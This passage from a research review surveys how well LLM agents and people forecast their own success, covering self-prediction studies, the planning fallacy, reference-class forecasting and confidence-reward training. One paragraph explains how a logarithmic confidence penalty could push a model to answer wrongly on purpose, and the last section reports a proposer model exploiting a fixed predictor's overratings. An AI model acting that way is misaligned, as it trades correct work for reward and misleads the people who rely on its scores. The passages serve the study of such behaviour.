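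Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity now gave better predictions than the best outsider, closing about 5% of the gap between that outsider and a perfect score. That is like raising the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.525. A model's own activity gave no advantage in maths. One explanation is that whether a model remembers a fact depends on that model, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem.

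Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, compared forecasts instead of internal activity. They trained Llama 3 70B and the unrelated Qwen2.5 72B to predict from a question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about as well. This measure could therefore easily miss a small advantage for Llama in predicting itself.

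### Asking a copy

Unlike a climber, a language model can run a copy of itself. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The descriptions included the person's race and gender, and the researchers asked what the model would have decided without knowing those details. They could check the answer by removing the details and asking again.

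The models were poor at estimating what they would have decided without the details. GPT-4.1's ordinary decisions differed from its decisions without the details by an average of 3.85 in log-odds, enough to turn a 50% chance of approval into 98%. When GPT-4.1 tried to estimate what it would have decided, the difference grew to 9.24. For Qwen, it grew from 1.34 to 5.46.

The researchers then let the models send a question to a fresh copy of themselves. When the copy received a description without race or gender, the models mostly adopted its answer, and their decisions came much closer to the decisions they made when those details were absent. But when asked what it would have decided, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy 35% of the time and Qwen 8%.

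These were decisions with no right answer, so there was no success to forecast. The method would also provide an accurate self-model for forecasting success, but it would not provide a world model. A copy that answers a trivia question has already attempted it, and a copy that places a real order has spent real money. To forecast a longer task this way, an agent would need somewhere safe for the copy to work, such as a duplicate of the files it is about to change.

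*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* also tested whether models can anticipate their own answers without running a copy of themselves. Models were shown a multiple-choice question they had answered in an earlier conversation, told that their answer was wrong, and asked to choose a different one. They could not see their earlier answer, so they had to work out what they would have said and avoid it. Several newer models changed their answers more often than when they were told only that their response had been lost. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 also became less certain of their choices, and choosing more randomly would change some answers without any self-knowledge.

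### From single answers to long tasks

Most of these tests concern a short answer or a general tendency, while an agent may need hundreds of actions to finish a task. The best evidence of self-simulation comes from predictions about a single word. Binder and colleagues' models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply. If the network simulates its output before replying, it may be able to simulate one word but not a whole review, and a software fix is usually longer than a review. Writing out the steps would give it more room to simulate, but the researchers did not allow this.

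Predictions based on a model's internal activity before it reasons can also become less accurate when the model reasons more. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used this activity to predict success in maths. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning level from low to high increased its success rate from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the AUROC of the predictions from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible method of reading the activity still reached 0.76, so the activity probably contained some of the information in a less accessible form.

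The same study found that the model's internal activity held more information about how hard problems are for people than about how hard they are for the model. On a set of competition problems, predictions from this activity had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the problems' difficulty for students, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. A model could use the information about human difficulty to make a reasonable forecast of its success without any information about its own abilities.

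Blandfort and Pawar included some longer tasks, but their models saw only the opening situation, so poor predictions there may reflect the difficulty of forecasting long interactions rather than a lack of self-knowledge. In the two tests of policy breaking, models predicted their own behavior better when asked about themselves (0.11 and 0.22) than when asked about AI agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves predicted that behavior about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21), so the improvement was not evidence of privileged access.

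In the experiments on software repairs and command-line tasks, models did not forecast one another's success, so the results can't show whether a model predicts its own success better than another model would. One small model correctly gave itself a low chance of completing a task that a larger model usually completed, but it could have based that forecast on the general weakness of small models at such tasks.

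Once an agent has started work, its internal activity can reveal more about whether it will succeed. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used this activity to predict which attempts would fail in a crafting game and a simulated online shop. For one small model in the game, the AUROC was already 0.86 after the first round. For another in the shop, it rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. An agent could use such predictions to stop a failing attempt early, but they come too late to help it decide whether to begin.

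## Experiments that try to correct the forecast

An experiment can test a suspected cause of bad forecasts by correcting it and checking whether the forecasts improve. For example, researchers can tell people how long tasks really took, in case they misremember, or list a task's steps, in case they leave some out. But many remedies also push every forecast in the same direction. Telling all students to add three days would make most of their forecasts more accurate, whatever had made them too early. A remedy is better evidence about a cause if people also become better at predicting which of their tasks will go well.

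### Reminding people how long tasks took

In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) told students how long they had taken on an earlier task before they predicted their time on a similar one. The tasks were counting paper and writing an essay. In a third experiment, they told people in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades how long a task took other people on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three experiments. The third is weak evidence of faulty memory, though, because other people's times would also help someone who remembered their own perfectly or had never done the task.

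Thomas and König found no such benefit from feedback, and another of their experiments suggests that poor memory was not the reason. They told 80 students how long a first task had taken and, a week later, asked half of them to recall the time before predicting the next task. The recalled times correlated at 0.97 with the real ones, but recalling them made no difference to the predictions. Students who were repeating the same essay overestimated the time it would take by 9% with the reminder and 6% without it. Students whose first task had been to build a toy castle underestimated the time for the essay by 12% with the reminder and 15% without it.

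### Forecasting from similar projects

Planners of large construction projects use a formal version of the outside view called reference-class forecasting. They choose a class of past projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, record how those projects turned out, and place the new project within the range of their outcomes. Suppose half of comparable railway lines cost at least 30% more than planned, and a fifth cost at least 60% more. A planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget adds 30% to the estimate, and one who wants an 80% chance adds 60%.

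Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, traces the method's first practical use to a 2004 study of transport costs by Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI. Planners have since applied it to dams, sports arenas, and oil and gas projects, and in 2005 the American Planning Association recommended using it alongside traditional methods. Friesdorf reports evidence from tests on large projects that the method reduces cost and time overruns.

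However, smaller overruns are not strong evidence of better forecasting. An overrun is the gap between the result and the forecast, so adding 30% to every budget shrinks overruns even if the planner knows nothing about the individual projects. The larger budget may also change the result, since a contractor who knows it includes 30% for surprises has less reason to save money. And a team that thinks its tunnel is unusual can still choose a reference class of tunnels that went well.

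Friesdorf tested the method on personal projects such as essays. In two studies with 322 people, reminding them how late they usually finish did not make their forecasts later. Four more studies, with 1,425 people, used a more structured exercise in which participants listed several similar projects, recalled when they had finished each one, and used this to forecast the new project. Their forecasts were less optimistic than those of control groups in three of the four studies. Across the last three studies, people who had compared past projects with their original expectations gave forecasts about three quarters of a day later than those of the main control groups, and their optimistic bias was about half a day smaller.

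In the final study, the control groups finished 0.44 days later than they had forecast, while the groups that used the method finished 0.42 days earlier. The difference was modest, at 0.38 standard deviations, and the method replaced an optimistic error with a pessimistic one of about the same size.

The recall exercise may have worked mainly as a hint to be less optimistic. In one study, participants recalled that they usually finished slightly earlier than expected, yet moved their new forecasts later. In another, people who made the same forecast twice moved it 0.31 days later, while those who recalled past projects between the two forecasts moved it 0.59 days later. The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

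People also didn't get better at forecasting which projects would finish early. In five of the six groups in the final study, the correlation between forecasts and results was between 0.33 and 0.50. In the sixth, which completed every step of the exercise, it was 0.09. With about 45 people in each group, the low figure may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest an improvement. Friesdorf considers the possibility of a "blunt, uncalibrated adjustment". If so, the method can reduce people's optimism without showing that the optimism came from neglecting past projects.

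### Listing the steps or the reasons for failure

If people imagine only the essentials of a task, listing its parts, which psychologists call unpacking, should lengthen their time estimates. Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* cites 2004 work by Kruger and Evans that found longer estimates and a smaller planning fallacy after unpacking. But Huang (2021) randomly assigned online workers to one of two surveys and found that unpacking a to-do list did not reduce the planning fallacy. A poster by Carney (2023) reports that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was a matter of chance. The poster does not establish whether the longer estimates were more accurate, and they would be less accurate for anyone who already overestimated the time a task would take.

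Other remedies also change how people imagine the task, by having them imagine several ways it could go, picture themselves as an observer would, or plan backwards from the finish. Friesdorf concludes that such methods have had some success but have rarely removed the bias completely.

Imagining failure before forecasting has even weaker support. Sanna and Schwarz reported in 2004 that students overcame both overconfidence and the planning fallacy by listing reasons why they might do badly in an upcoming exam. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) failed to replicate these effects. The Polish exam study described earlier also found no benefit from considering obstacles, although its students chose whether to do so. People seldom mention possible problems when they forecast, and these experiments give little reason to think that mentioning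 them would correct the forecast.

### Rewarding an agent for accurate confidence

Engineers can go further with an AI agent by training it on the results of its own attempts. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this way in the household game ALFWorld, the text adventure TextWorld and the simulated online shop WebShop. After choosing each action, the agent wrote its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed.

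In live training, the agent tried each task six times. If two attempts succeeded, every step in those two received the label 1, and every step in the other four received the label 0. Nobody had to judge whether an individual step was good. The agent then earned a reward for the confidence c it had stated at each step:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is the label. This is 1 minus the squared error that goes into the Brier score.

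Suppose the true probability of success is p. The agent then receives 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² with probability 1 − p, so its average reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The agent can change only the last term, which is zero when c = p and lowers the reward otherwise. With a 30% chance of success, it earns 0.79 on average by stating 30%, 0.70 by stating 0% and 0.43 by stating 90%. Using the absolute error instead of the squared error would reward exaggeration, because the agent would do best by stating 0% whenever success was less likely than failure and 100% whenever it was more likely.

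Training increases the probability of actions and confidence statements that did better than the average for the same task. Hathidara also ran a version on recorded attempts by the untrained agent, with only one recording per game, so each step's label came from a single result. The table gives each signal's AUROC for ranking steps from successful attempts above steps from failed ones.

| | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and output length only |
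|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

After training, the tenth of steps with the highest confidence came from successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step did. Yet step number and output length alone predicted success better in two of the three environments. An attempt normally stops when it succeeds, while a failing one continues until the steps run out, so a late step probably comes from a failure.

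After Hathidara removed the part of the trained confidence that step number and output length could explain, the remainder still predicted success, with AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with roughly 0.5 before training. The WebShop result is uncertain because the test contained only about 20 successes.

Before training, the model's uncertainty about which words to write predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three environments, with AUROCs of 0.74, 0.67 and 0.81. Training may therefore have partly taught the agent to report information it already contained.

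In live training on ALFWorld, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that success is rare. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Always stating 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054, and the trained agents did little better, scoring between 0.044 and 0.054. The success rate stayed at about 20% of attempts after training.

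The exact reward also affects the forecast. One version added a bonus of 0.4c(1 − c), where c is the stated chance of success, to keep the agent from always stating 0% or 100%. With this bonus, an agent whose true chance is p does best by stating (p + 0.2) / 1.4, which is about 18% for a true chance of 5.7%. The agent trained with this reward stated 16% on average, so its remaining overconfidence probably came from the bonus rather than from poor learning.

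### Difficulty, position and foresight

An agent's confidence can rank steps well because some tasks are easier, because some steps come later in an attempt, or because the agent can tell that this particular attempt is going well. Hathidara separated these explanations by restricting which steps the AUROC compares.

Averaging the agent's confidence over each task measures how well that confidence tracks task difficulty. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task controls for difficulty. Comparing them at the same step number also controls for position in the attempt, leaving only foresight about the attempt. Position matters little in the first three steps, where a forecast using only the step number has an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level.

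The table shows the results for ALFWorld, with the range across the four rewards.

| Steps compared | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First step, across all tasks | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| First three steps, across all tasks | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| First three steps, averaged by task | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| First three steps, same task | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| All steps, same task and step number | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.69 |

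The forecast improves most clearly at the first step, before the agent has seen the result of any action. When Hathidara had the untrained agent always write its most likely reply, it predicted a 50% chance of success on all 64 tasks. After training, it could recognise some of the tasks it would fail.

It did not become measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Only 15 to 20 tasks had both successes and failures, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement. There may also be little difference to detect at the first step, because all attempts at a task begin in the same situation. If later choices decide the result, even a perfect forecaster would give every attempt the same probability at that point. Forecasting the result of a particular attempt becomes more useful once the work has started.

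The results in TextWorld were more hopeful but unclear. On tasks that allowed a direct comparison, the agent's within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps. But across all suitable tasks, the trained agent reached only 0.51 over the first three steps, while an agent rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format reached 0.52. Hathidara could not determine whether the accuracy reward caused the gain.

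Recognising hard tasks is valuable for a forecast made in advance. The training's success shows that the untrained agent's statements left out predictable differences between tasks, but it does not show that the agent had been simulating its attempts badly or that it began to simulate them well.

### Other ways to use past results

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains language models to state their confidence along with each answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns 0, minus the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and that score. This improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, including on kinds of questions outside the training data. Ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, made calibration worse, which suggests that it is one source of overconfidence in these models. However, the models stated their confidence alongside an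 answer, so the experiment did not test forecasts made before attempting a task.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that combining the two rewards could lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose so that it can be certain of being wrong. With the squared error, this is never the better choice, because an honest model with a probability p of being right scores p² on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. A logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can reverse this. At p = 0.5, the honest model would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

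An agent can also use its record without further training, simply by reading it. In *REHEARSE* (2025), a model first plays 50 rounds of a quiz that scores its confidence. Then, before each new question, it reads a list of its past answers, confidence and results, with a note on whether it has been overconfident. The list shows details that an average would hide, such as whether a few very confident mistakes caused most of the error. But a record does not help every model. In the experiment with programming contracts, GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts.

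A record of failures may even cause more failures. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that issue commands to other software. Seeing a failed command and its error message made every model more likely to write the same command again. When the models wrote their most likely next command, they repeated the failed one word for word in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before they had seen it. Most of the effect came from having the command in the text, regardless of the error message's content. Showing an agent its full record could therefore lower the success rate it is trying to forecast. A summary without the failed commands might be safer.

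### Correcting the average without improving the ranking

Recalibration adjusts an agent's stated probabilities to match its past results. In the ten-task example at the beginning, this removed the overconfidence but left AUROC at 0.71, because it didn't change the order of the forecasts. An engineer choosing the five most promising tasks would still choose the same five.

Calibration and ranking can move in opposite directions. Kaddour and colleagues combined GPT's forecast before each software repair with its review afterwards. Using the lower of the two numbers gave a calibration error of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.57, while using the higher gave a worse calibration error of 0.44 but a better AUROC of 0.68. Claude showed the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the lower number and 0.65 for the higher. Lower forecasts are therefore not always more informative, though with only 100 tasks,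 the differences in ranking may be luck.

### When tasks or skills change

A correction learned from past results can make forecasts less accurate when the agent improves. Suppose an agent predicts an 80% chance of success but succeeds half the time, so engineers lower its 80% forecasts to 50%. If a new version still predicts 80% but succeeds 75% of the time, its own forecast is only 5 points too high, while the corrected one is 25 points too low. If the tasks get harder instead, even the corrected forecast will be too high.

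People make similar mistakes when they carry over experience from one task to another. *The role of prior task experience in temporal misestimation* reports that people overestimated the duration of a short task after doing a similar but longer one, and underestimated the duration of a long task after doing a similar but shorter one. An accurate record of how long the earlier task took would not prevent these errors.

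Training can also make a fixed forecaster out of date. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one language model proposes research experiments and learns from a second model's predictions of their results, instead of waiting for every real result. Agreement between the predictions and the real merits of competing proposals was measured on a scale from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). With a fixed predictor, it fell from 0.69 after 16 training steps to −0.42 after 128.

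The proposing model had moved towards proposals that the predictor overrated. Proposals for training a small chatbot grew from 30% of the total to 79% by step 64. When the researchers periodically ran some of the proposed experiments and gave the predictor the real results, agreement stayed positive, and chatbot proposals fell to 8% of the total after the first update.
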